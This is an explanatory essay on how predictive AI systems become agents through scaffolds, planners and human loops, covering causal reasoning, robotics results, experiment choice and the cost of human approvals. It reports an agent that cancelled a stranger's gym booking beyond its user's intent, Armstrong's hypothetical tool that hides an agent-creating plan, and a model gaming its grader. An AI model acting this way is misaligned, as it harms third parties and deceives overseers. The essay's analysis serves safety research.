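The `do` in the program matters because the people in the predictor's data chose their actions for reasons. Imagine that the theatre's records look like this:

| Demand | Share of shows | How often managers cut the price | Sell-outs with a cut | Sell-outs without a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Strong | 50% | 10% | 90% | 80% |

A price cut helps whether demand is weak or strong. But managers mostly cut prices when a show is selling badly, so only 28% of the shows with a price cut sold out, compared with 66% of the others. A program that relied only on these figures would never cut the price.

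The two calculations differ in how they weight demand, $d$:

$$P(G\mid a)=\sum_d P(G\mid a,d)\,P(d\mid a),\qquad P(G\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_d P(G\mid a,d)\,P(d).$$

The calculation on the left is *conditioning*, which treats the price cut as evidence that demand is weak. The one on the right is *intervening*, which leaves the estimate of demand unchanged because the program's decision to cut the price is not evidence of how many people want to come. Intervening gives a 55% chance of a sell-out with a price cut and about 43% without one, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to cut the price.

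*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how badly a predictor can go wrong when it conditions on its own actions. In one example, a prize is in one of two boxes, and a model learns from an expert who knows where it is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that information, so it picks at random. If it conditions on its choice, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, because the expert never chose the wrong box. The correct probability is one half, which the model gives if it treats its choice as an intervention.

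Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion and illustrate it with an imagined fast-food chatbot. The chatbot says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then repeats its first answer when the customer asks again. They conclude that a system can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the mere fact that it took them.

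The same problem affects decision transformers and other methods that start from a successful result and predict which actions usually came before it. In the theatre's records, managers had cut the price before only about 26% of the sell-outs, because most sell-outs happened when demand was strong. A program that chose actions this way would therefore usually leave the price unchanged, although cutting it is always better.

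The error disappears if the history shows the hidden factor. Once ticket sales in the history show that demand is weak, conditioning and intervening both give a 20% chance of a sell-out after a price cut. This may partly explain why language models often work well as agents despite learning from recorded text, since a long prompt can contain most of what the original author knew. When something important is missing, the predictor needs information about what causes what, which the records alone may not provide.

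### The Scientist AI could be converted the same way

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by LawZero researchers, warns that bad actors could turn the Scientist AI into an unguarded agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes. They would ask it what to do to achieve a goal, such as building a dangerous new weapon, and give it the resulting observations after each action. The paper relies on guardrails, security around the system, and laws to prevent this.

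The later, more formal plan may make the conversion easier. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer questions about interventions, which lets the guardrail estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer or takes an action. An agent needs the probability that it will reach its goal if it takes an action. Both are probabilities of an outcome given an action, so a predictor good enough to check an agent's actions is probably also good enough to choose them.

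Bengio and colleagues also make the predictor stateless, so it keeps no memory from one question to the next. This makes it harder for a hidden goal inside the predictor to persist over many questions. Developers can still build an agent from a stateless predictor, because the program above stores the history itself and includes it in every question.

### Language models with tools

A language model needs less code, since it can suggest actions as well as assess them. A developer writes a prompt that states the goal and lists commands the model can use, such as searching the web or running a program. When the model's continuation contains a command, the code around the model, called a scaffold, runs it, pastes the result into the text and calls the model again. The model only produces tokens and does nothing between calls. The scaffold turns some of those tokens into actions and keeps the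 process going.

People tried to turn predictors into agents almost as soon as they could. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI offering outside developers access to GPT-3, someone connected the model to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. In 2023, open-source programs such as AutoGPT let anyone type in a goal, which GPT-4 would break into smaller tasks and attempt one after another. The first public attempts mostly failed. Meanwhile, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a virtual machine for running code, as well as plugins that connected it to other companies' services.

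By 2026 this arrangement had become a main selling point. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, it claimed, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Better scaffolds explain only part of this progress. Developers now also train their leading models to act, using reinforcement learning on huge numbers of tasks with software tools, so today's products are poor evidence of how well a predictor without that training would perform in a loop. GPT-3 in 2020 was much closer to such a predictor, but it was also far weaker at prediction than today's models.

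Tools can give a model more ways to act than its user has in mind. *AI Safety*, which Bengio wrote with Qinghua Lu of the Australian research agency CSIRO, retells a case that ABC News reported in August 2026. An Australian man was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his OpenClaw agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the first person on the list, which the software interface behind the gym's booking page allowed but the page itself did not. This moved the man up to third. He immediately asked the agent to undo the removal, but it could not restore the other customer's place.

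### A world model with a planner

Robotics provides a cleaner example of a predictor becoming an agent, because one well-documented system used no reward at any stage. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta built *V-JEPA 2*, a *world model*, which in robotics means a network that predicts how a scene will change. They used it to control robot arms.

The researchers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. The network had to fill in hidden parts of each clip, using a compressed description of the scene rather than pixels, so it could ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the position of each blade of grass. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from generating the future to predicting the parts of it that matter.

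Training on video alone doesn't teach a network what a robot's movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms that people operated by remote control. For each quarter of a second, the network received the current scene and the arm's movement, and had to predict the next scene. The clips included successful and failed attempts, with no labels to tell them apart.

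Up to this point the system was only a predictor. To make it act, Assran and colleagues gave it a photograph of the desired result and added a planner, which looks for the movements $a_{1:T}$ that minimise

$$\left\lVert \hat z(a_{1:T}) - z_{\text{goal}}\right\rVert_1.$$

Here $\hat z$ is the predicted description of the scene after the movements, $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the description of the photograph, and the bars denote the distance between them. This distance serves the same purpose as the probability of a sell-out in the theatre program.

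The planner generates 800 random movements and has the network predict the result of each. It keeps the movements whose predicted results are closest to the goal, generates 800 more that resemble them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot then makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the planner starts again. Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan and shifts the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres.

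Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements directly.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
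| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each task had only twenty trials, so small differences between the systems are unreliable, but most of the differences are large. A network trained only to predict, combined with a simple search, beat a network trained to copy successful behaviour.

The system still needed a lot of human help. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, so people had done part of the planning. Longer plans are difficult because errors build up with each predicted step and the number of possible plans grows exponentially.

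This experiment matters for the safety debate because the agency came from the planner. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained on a fixed dataset, with no reward for moving a cup. Training without rewards may keep goals out of a predictor, but it does not stop someone from adding a goal later and using the predictor to pursue it.

### How much the added code contributes

Assran and colleagues ran the same planning method with a different predictor, a video generator called Cosmos. With Cosmos, the planner reached a target position in 80% of trials but never picked up an object and placed it. Because Cosmos is slow, planning each movement took four minutes, even with a tenth as many candidates per round. The planner's performance therefore depended on both the quality of the predictions and how quickly it could get them.

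Changing how a model is connected to the world can matter as much as changing the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot, or when they have simple tools for orienting themselves.

More ready-made help is not always better, though. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, connected GPT-6 Astra to a two-armed robot in different ways. When Astra controlled the movements using camera images, it succeeded in 90% of trials on a difficult object-selection test, compared with 30% for a classical control system. When it could only choose from a menu of preset motions, it succeeded in 25% of trials on an easier test. The supervised controllers in Anthropic's tests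 probably helped because they supplied a skill the models lacked. Astra could already control the robot's movements, and the menu prevented it from doing so.

New models have also improved results quickly. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times per task. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

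Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well language models could control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. The notes and code are part of the scaffold because they held everything the model had kept from practice. Each model was tested together with its notes and code, so its score cannot show how much they contributed.

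General models now seem to need little specialized work to control robots. In November 2026, language models held the top two places in a ranking of robot-control systems in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Williams describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had advertised for its skill with computers, to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five tries.

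### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

So far, people have decided to add the loop. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argues that a tool AI might propose adding it. Suppose someone asks the tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be smarter and faster than anyone on the staff. If so, the best plan for almost any goal would be to run the tool as an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

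This need not be explicit in the plan, which might copy the tool's software into another system or arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Armstrong adds that, depending on its preferences, the tool might hide this part of the plan.

One commenter replied that a tool does nothing by default, and that if it is told to do a limited task and stop, creating an agent that carries on would break the instruction. Armstrong answered that stopping after suggesting a plan doesn't limit what the plan contains. Another critic found the scenario too vague and expected advanced tools to develop gradually from earlier tools that had never turned themselves into agents. Armstrong granted that his argument clearly held only in a simple made-up case, and that the real question was how far it applied beyond that case.

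Despite the word "want" in the title, the argument doesn't assume that a tool has any wish to be free. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of winning a contract if its staff negotiate and a 60% chance if it lets the AI negotiate alone. A tool that ranks plans by the chance of winning will correctly put the second plan first. To hide the plan's real nature, however, the tool would have to favour plans according to how likely people are to adopt them.

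A strict predictor is less exposed, since it proposes no plans. But if someone asks about running it as an agent, it may truthfully forecast a high probability of success. Armstrong's argument therefore bears more on developers' temptation to run a predictor as an agent than on the risk that the predictor will rebel. The better the predictor, the more often its forecasts will support letting it act, unless the question also covers what could go wrong.

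A commenter on Armstrong's post asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Nobody in the discussion had a good answer, and since 2020 developers seem to have turned language models into agents much as the commenter feared.

### Is acting on an oracle's answers enough?

Some critics think the conversion happens earlier, as soon as people act on an oracle's answers. The theatre example gives this view some support. If the manager typed in every question and always carried out the highest-scoring action, the theatre would do exactly what it did under the program, though she would spend more time on it.

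When a theatre manager uses a predictor to try to sell out a show, the two together pursue that goal. The predictor would give the same answers to the same questions if a rival asked them in order to keep the theatre empty. The usual reply is that agency depends on how a model was trained, but that concerns the model rather than the whole system.

The difference matters when people want to stop running the model as an agent. If a predictor is part of an agent only because of the loop around it, deleting the loop removes the goal. But a model trained on the results of its actions may keep the habits it learned even after someone disconnects its tools, and those habits may affect its answers when it is used as an oracle.

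The manager also does more than pass messages, because if she is paying attention she can refuse to send a misleading email even if it has the highest score. She is less likely to do so if questions arrive faster than she can think about them, or if the predictor has been right so often that she stops checking. The critics' claim is therefore too strong for someone who asks for a forecast and then makes up her own mind, but about right for an organisation that automatically follows the top score.

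### Putting the agency in readable code

LawZero accepts that some users will need a system that acts. Bengio and colleagues propose to put any agency the system needs into scaffold code that people can inspect, and to have the predictor check the actions. Audited rules must cover every choice the scaffold makes, including the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. They acknowledge that the whole system may then be an agent even though the predictor is not.

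This has advantages over an agent whose goals are somewhere in a trained network. An auditor can read the theatre program's goal, which actions it may take and when it has to stop. Developers can change the goal by editing a line of text, rather than retraining a model and hoping that the new goal replaces the old one.

However, readable code does not make behaviour predictable. Reading the few lines that tell a chess program to search for a win won't reveal its next move. A goal can also be worded too simply. A loop with the goal of moving a customer up a gym's waiting list would give a very high score to cancelling someone else's place. A guardrail would block this only if somebody had listed it as a harm.

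Some of the agency may come from outside the scaffold's code. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to get its proposals from an untrusted AI agent and use the predictor to screen them. People could then audit the screening but not the source of the proposals. The researchers leave the safety of such systems, and the rules for more capable scaffolds, to future work.

In the software-patch example from *AI Safety*, the scaffold proposes a patch, and the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the security flaw, to interrupt an essential service, and to introduce a new weakness. A separate layer of code compares these estimates with limits people set beforehand. It then allows the installation, requires more checks or a person's approval, or blocks the patch and switches to a safer alternative.

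Suppose the predictor gives the patch a 95% chance of repairing the flaw and a 4% chance of interrupting the service, and the limit for interruptions is 2%. The code would hold the patch back, but the server would remain open to attack. Bengio and colleagues say that a system that acts needs a cautious default for when a proposed action looks too risky. Here, someone would have to decide in advance whether that default is to leave the server running with the flaw or take it offline.

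## What acting adds to a model's knowledge

A system that never acts might also predict worse than one that does. Scientists learn a great deal by changing something and watching what happens, and a system that only reads other people's records cannot do this. If this disadvantage is large, agents would beat a general predictor even at forecasting.

The second half of Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the fullest case that acting adds to a model's knowledge. Branwen argues that the skills an agent uses to choose actions also help it learn, so agents will end up more intelligent than tools as well as more useful.

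### Choosing what to compute and what to learn from

Branwen uses "action" to mean any choice a system makes about its own computation, training or data, as well as anything it does in the outside world.

| Level | Example of a choice | Effect outside the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Which parts of a question to focus on, and how long to work on it | None |
| Training | Which stored examples to study next | None |
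| Design | How many layers the network should have | None |
| Data | Which new examples people should label | Some extra work for people |
| Environment | Which experiment to run | Possibly large |

Choosing data well can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a chemical kills cells above some concentration between 0 and 1,000 units, and a laboratory wants to find this threshold to within one unit. Testing concentrations at random takes roughly 1,000 tests. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes only ten, because each test halves the range and $2^{10}=1{,}024$. In general, for an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of tests falls from around $1/\varepsilon$ to around $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Branwen cites this result for a toy problem. Real tests are noisy, so the reduction is smaller, though Branwen also mentions gains of 50% or more from adaptive experiments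 over designs that divide the subjects evenly.

Branwen uses the program AlphaGo as an example of learning from an environment. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human Go games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Self-play let it explore positions missing from the human records. Branwen argues that such gaps are common because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records rarely show what happens after one. Random data, on the other hand, rarely shows success. For example, a record of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips to learn from.

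A predictor can also do most of what the table lists. Language models already choose which parts of a text to focus on, and a training program can pick the most useful examples from a fixed dataset without rewarding the model for any effect on the world. The predictor's disadvantage comes from the last two rows. AlphaGo is a borderline case because its games took place entirely inside a computer, but it learned from the results of its own moves. Bengio and colleagues rule out training the Scientist AI this way.

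### An agent can always decline to act

Branwen also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to do nothing except answer questions, and then it behaves exactly like a tool. Every way of behaving that is open to a tool is therefore open to an agent as well. If $A(\pi)$ is the accuracy of a way of behaving $\pi$, then

$$\max_{\pi\,\in\,\text{agents}}A(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi\,\in\,\text{tools}}A(\pi).$$

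The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while developers can only use the systems that training produces. Branwen's two conditions are that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and a long enough horizon to benefit from its exploration.

Whether an agent outperforms a tool can depend heavily on how long the two are compared. For example, a tool might answer 80% of questions correctly, while an agent answers 60% of its first 500 correctly as it learns to use experiments, and 85% after that. The agent would be 100 correct answers behind after the first 500 questions and would then gain one back for every 20 further questions, so it would catch up after 2,500 questions in total. In a subject that produces 300 questions a year, that would take just over eight years.

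Branwen concedes that agents are harder to build than tools, can need much more computing power to train, and may need either more or less data. The advantage claimed for agents is better performance after long training, so a developer with a fixed budget might still get more accuracy from a tool.

The proof also assumes that an agent that can forecast honestly will do so. Training could produce such an agent, but it might not, because developers usually train agents to get results. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 model suggest that this can teach a model to give whatever answer its grader rewards.

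Finally, the proof compares an agent with a tool on its own. Laboratory scientists using a predictor can also run experiments, and the inequality does not show that an agent would know more than the scientists and the predictor together.

### Questions that observation cannot settle

A more basic objection is that some facts about cause and effect never show up in passive observations. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that working out the right causal model from correlations requires either making causal assumptions or taking actions. If A and B are correlated, A might cause B, B might cause A, something else might cause both, or the data might come from an unusual selection of cases.

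Suppose a survey asks people about late-night phone use and sleep:

| | Sleep badly | Sleep well |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy phone use | 40% | 10% |
| Light phone use | 10% | 40% |

According to theory A, phones disturb sleep. Half of people use their phones heavily, and 80% of these heavy users sleep badly, compared with 20% of everyone else. According to theory B, people who can't sleep pick up their phones. Half of people sleep badly, and 80% of these bad sleepers use their phones heavily, compared with 20% of good sleepers. Both theories predict that $0.5\times0.8=40\%$ of people use their phones heavily and sleep badly, and they give the same percentages for the other three combinations of phone use and sleep.

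A bigger survey would not help. If $D$ is the survey data, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)},$$

because both theories give the data the same probability. However many people answer, the odds stay where they started.

Researchers can find out which theory is right by taking phones away from a randomly chosen group. Theory A predicts that 20% of the group will then sleep badly, and theory B predicts 50%. Before the experiment, a predictor that gives the theories equal weight would predict 35%, which is wrong under either theory.

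The same limit applies to the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues accept that the data will leave some causal models indistinguishable. In their harmless example, one model has an object's mass in kilograms determine its mass in pounds, and another has the reverse. Their accuracy argument also assumes that, as the training data grow, they will reveal as much about causal structure as all the observable facts together could. No training method can make this true, because it depends on what data people collect.

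A commenter on the forum post replied that causal assumptions are easier to find than the post implies, since causes generally come before their effects. Bengio and colleagues also make this assumption and exclude models in which a later event causes an earlier one. If the survey had recorded that people used their phones at eleven and slept badly afterwards, that would count against theory B, at least for that night.

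But time order does not rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose half of people are under stress, and stress separately raises the chances of heavy phone use and of bad sleep, each from about 11% to 89%. This theory also reproduces the survey table, but if it is true, taking phones away would not affect sleep. The post's author told the commenter that time order would not solve much, which is right in this example.

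The commenter also suggested assuming that people are usually right when they call something a cause. The author replied that a system relying on this would be "a knowledge indexing AI" and not a scientist. That description is fair for causes nobody has discovered yet, but people who write that one thing causes another are often reporting an experiment.

### Learning from other people's experiments

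A predictor can learn from an experiment without running it. If a medical journal reports that researchers assigned a treatment at random, the report contains the same evidence about cause and effect whoever reads it. The Scientist AI's training data would include medical studies, replicated measurements, and records of what happened when people or programs used tools.

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues trained systems on recordings of random actions in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Systems trained on longer recordings could reach goals that took more steps. Random actions are informative because nobody chose them for a reason that might also affect the result. The robot system V-JEPA 2-AC also learned from recordings.

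Recordings work less well in large environments, where random actions almost never reach the interesting situations, as in Branwen's example of the robot arm. They also contain only the experiments that someone thought of and had the means to run, so somebody has to run a new experiment to answer a new question.

Bengio and colleagues would leave that to people or to the scaffold. The scaffold could also search the web or query databases, but only to make the answer to the current question more accurate, and the results may reach the predictor only as information to take into account. New documents must be sorted into facts and claims in the same way as the training data. If a trained component picks the searches, developers must judge it by how much it improves the predictions, never by the searches' effects on the world.

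### Working out which experiment to run

The predictor can still help to choose the experiments. A useful experiment is one whose result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, and this depends only on probabilities. If $T$ is the true theory and $o$ is a possible result, the expected information gain is

$$H(T)-\sum_o P(o)\,H(T\mid o),\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the theories. Two equally likely theories have an uncertainty of 1 bit.

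Suppose the theory that phones disturb sleep and the theory that bad sleepers pick up their phones each have a probability of 0.5. The proposed experiment is to take away one volunteer's phone for a night.

1. The chance that the volunteer sleeps badly is 0.2 under theory A and 0.5 under theory B, so overall it is $0.5\times0.2+0.5\times0.5=0.35$.
2. If the volunteer sleeps badly, the probability of theory A falls to $0.1/0.35=0.29$, which leaves 0.86 bits of uncertainty.
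3. If the volunteer sleeps well, it rises to $0.4/0.65=0.62$, which leaves 0.96 bits.
4. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.35\times0.86+0.65\times0.96=0.93$ bits, so the expected gain is 0.07 bits.

The same method can rank other studies:

| Proposed study | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Survey another 1,000 people | 0 bits |
| Take one volunteer's phone away for a night | 0.07 bits |
| Take 20 volunteers' phones away for a night | 0.74 bits |

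Every number in this calculation is a forecast. The predictor estimates what would happen under each theory, ordinary code does the arithmetic, and people decide whether to go ahead. There are far too many possible experiments to list, so LawZero's 2025 plan adds a separate model that proposes promising ones. This model would learn from simulated results, which the predictor generates by assuming one of its theories is true and forecasting the outcome.

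Information gain doesn't measure harm. Giving volunteers large doses of an untested drug, for example, could be very informative. In the 2025 plan, a guardrail therefore screens proposed experiments before people carry them out.

The ranking also depends on having the right theories. If nobody has considered stress, and half the volunteers still sleep badly without their phones, the result will seem to confirm that bad sleep causes phone use. But the stress theory predicts the same result. Telling the two theories apart would take a different experiment, such as improving people's sleep and seeing whether they use their phones less.

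### How well models predict experiments

A model's choice of experiments can be only as good as its forecasts of their results. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, tested models' forecasts with 405 questions about real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question described an experiment's set-up and asked for the outcome. All the experiments came from studies published after March 2025, so the models could not have seen the results in training.

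The 15 models tested answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at knowing which of their own answers to trust. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% on questions they thought they could answer without it. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% even when they reported high confidence and rated the question as easy to predict.

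Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but notes the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. The expert notes helped partly by repeating facts the models could already recall when asked directly.

These results support the claim that experiments add a lot, because neither people nor models could predict most of the outcomes. They don't show that acting makes a system a better forecaster, since the experts, many of whom presumably run experiments, did no better overall than the models. The poor calibration is a bigger problem for a predictor meant to propose experiments. If it assigns a wrong result a probability close to one, it will expect to learn almost nothing from testing it and will never suggest the experiment that would correct the error.

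The leading models in the test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now about a year old. They had also been trained with reinforcement learning. A system trained to match a Bayesian posterior might be better calibrated, but no published result shows that yet.

### How well models choose experiments

A more recent benchmark, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. It gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or adjusting an existing model. The model under test, the Researcher, could only describe experiments in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The Researcher then proposed another experiment, and the cycle repeated until the pair had used 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip or 120 hours had passed.

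Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They scored each model by how much less computing time it needed to match that attempt. A model that needs 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 hours gets a score of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. But Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any smaller improvement.

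The most relevant comparison for a predictor used Opus 4.8 in both roles. It scored 0.84 when it proposed experiments for a separate coding agent to run, and 0.80 when it wrote and ran all the code itself. The difference is well within the margin of error, so separating the model from the coding work did not measurably lower its score. But the margin is wide enough that the separation could have lowered the score by about 30% or raised it by about 65%.

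This is good evidence that a system can direct research without running the experiments, but weaker evidence that it can do so without goals. The Researcher was trying to maximize its score, could cancel experiments partway through, and had already learned to act as an agent. The separate coding agent was also much faster than a human laboratory would be.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested pure prediction. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the benchmark, along with the results of earlier experiments in the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. They measured the error relative to how much scores had usually changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation in the results makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and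 on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030.

An experiment is unnecessary if a model can already predict its result, so better prediction reduces the need to act. More thinking may also reduce it. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of sitting idle, it often wrote numerical predictions in advance and searched the literature more widely. It used experiments about 1.4 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval includes no improvement.

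The benchmark starts from a problem someone else has chosen and gives a clear score within minutes. On four problems where the researchers hid the scoring method, Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, but most science is closer to the version with hidden scoring. Choosing worthwhile problems is also difficult to test. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 choices between two AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers would agree with its answers only 77% of the time.

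### What capable agents must know

Agents and predictors need much of the same knowledge. Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof covers environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, and in which every state is reachable from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, and $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then work out the probability $P$ that an action leads to a particular state, with an error of at most

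$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an action works half the time, an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 101 steps reveals the action's success probability to within about 7.5 percentage points. For goals of up to 1,001 steps, the margin shrinks to about 2.4 points.

The method is to have the agent choose between two goals that can't both be met. For example, before pressing a switch 100 times, a robot might have to commit to either the goal that the switch works at most 70 times or the goal that it works more than 70 times. A competent robot's choice reveals whether the switch works more than about 70% of the time. Further choices with different numbers narrow down the switch's success rate.

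The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to settings the original proof did not cover, including those where the agent sees only part of its environment.

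The theorem shows that a capable agent has a good model of the world, not that a system has to be an agent to have one. It leaves open how the agent got that knowledge and whether a system that never acts could have it too. In the paper's experiment, the agent's knowledge came from recordings of random actions.

An agent can also reach its goals without understanding what causes what. Richens and colleagues describe an environment with two features that change at the same time, one of which causes the other. An agent can reach every goal there without knowing which is the cause, because it only needs to know how its actions affect the two together. To find out which is the cause, it would have to run an experiment that changes one feature separately, and it might have no reason to do this unless its goals required it.

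The theorem might even help people who want a predictor. If the method worked on large systems, they could extract a world model from a capable agent and use it without the agent. But they would first have to train the agent, which carries the risk that a predictor is supposed to avoid.

### Where human experimenters can make up the difference

None of these tests compares a model trained only on records with one that gathered its own data on the same budget, so any overall figure for the handicap would be a guess. The handicap clearly varies with the task. It should be close to zero for questions that existing records can answer, including those that past experiments have settled. For a new causal question, the predictor may be unable to answer at all until somebody runs an experiment, so its disadvantage is the time and money people need to run it.

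How much people slow down a series of experiments, relative to its length, depends on how long each experiment takes. If a laboratory runs $n$ experiments one after another, each lasting $t$, and people add a delay $h$ to each, the total time is $n(t+h)$. If each experiment lasts 30 days and people need a day to approve and set up the next one, they add about 3% to the total. If each experiment is a one-minute software test and people take an hour, the work takes 61 times as long as it would without the delay.

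People can reduce the delay by running more experiments at once. In the search for a lethal concentration, a laboratory could test 31 evenly spaced concentrations together, then another 31 within the gap that contains the threshold. That takes 62 tests instead of ten, but only two rounds. This works when tests are cheap and people can plan them in advance, but less well when each result changes which question is worth asking next, as it often does in open-ended research.

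Human experimenters could therefore make up most of the difference in medicine, biology and other fields where the experiments themselves are slow. They could make up much less of it in robot control or software development, where an agent can learn from thousands of quick attempts in a day. Code could run the quick tests instead of people, but if the code repeatedly chose experiments and acted on the results, the whole system would be an agent, even if its only goal were to learn.

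## Why developers would choose agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that few companies with a good general predictor would only sell forecasts and leave customers to act on them. Gwern Branwen claims that acting makes a system more intelligent, and also makes a simpler, economic argument that agents will beat tools in any competitive market because they are faster and do what customers want.

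### The cost of waiting for people

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it speeds up. If a part that takes a share $p$ of the total time becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times faster. However large $s$ gets, this can never exceed $1/(1-p)$.

Suppose a job has twenty steps. At each one, a model takes 1 minute to propose an action and a person takes 9 minutes to read and approve it, so the job takes 200 minutes. An infinitely fast model would save 20 minutes, while removing the approvals would save 180 and make the job ten times as fast.

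The gain from removing people grows as the model gets faster:

| Machine time per step | Job with approvals | Job without approvals | Speed-up from removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 380 minutes | 200 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 1 minute | 200 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 times |
| 6 seconds | 182 minutes | 2 minutes | 91 times |

Branwen applies the law to high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half of the delay, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast. Trading firms therefore keep few people in the process, which makes it hard to step in when something goes wrong. Branwen cites Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. Branwen adds that replacing a person with an AI can be justified if the AI is much faster or cheaper,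 even if it is worse in other ways.

A company can save most of the time without removing every approval. If the person approved a plan at the start and checked the result at the end, the twenty-step job would take 38 minutes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends human decisions at points chosen according to how risky and reversible each action is, because people cannot approve every action in a long chain. Developers could relax these requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is a sensible compromise for agents, but the system is no longer a pure predictor, because it acts by itself between the checks.

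### Reviewers who stop checking

The case for human approval also weakens if people are bad at it. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players who weren't grandmasters let programs do most of the playing and won games by choosing well among the suggested moves. From about 2007, results increasingly depended on human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings.

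Chess probably overstates the problem, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning and a strong program needs no human help choosing a goal. But a person who approves a company's emails may know things about its customers that nobody has told the model.

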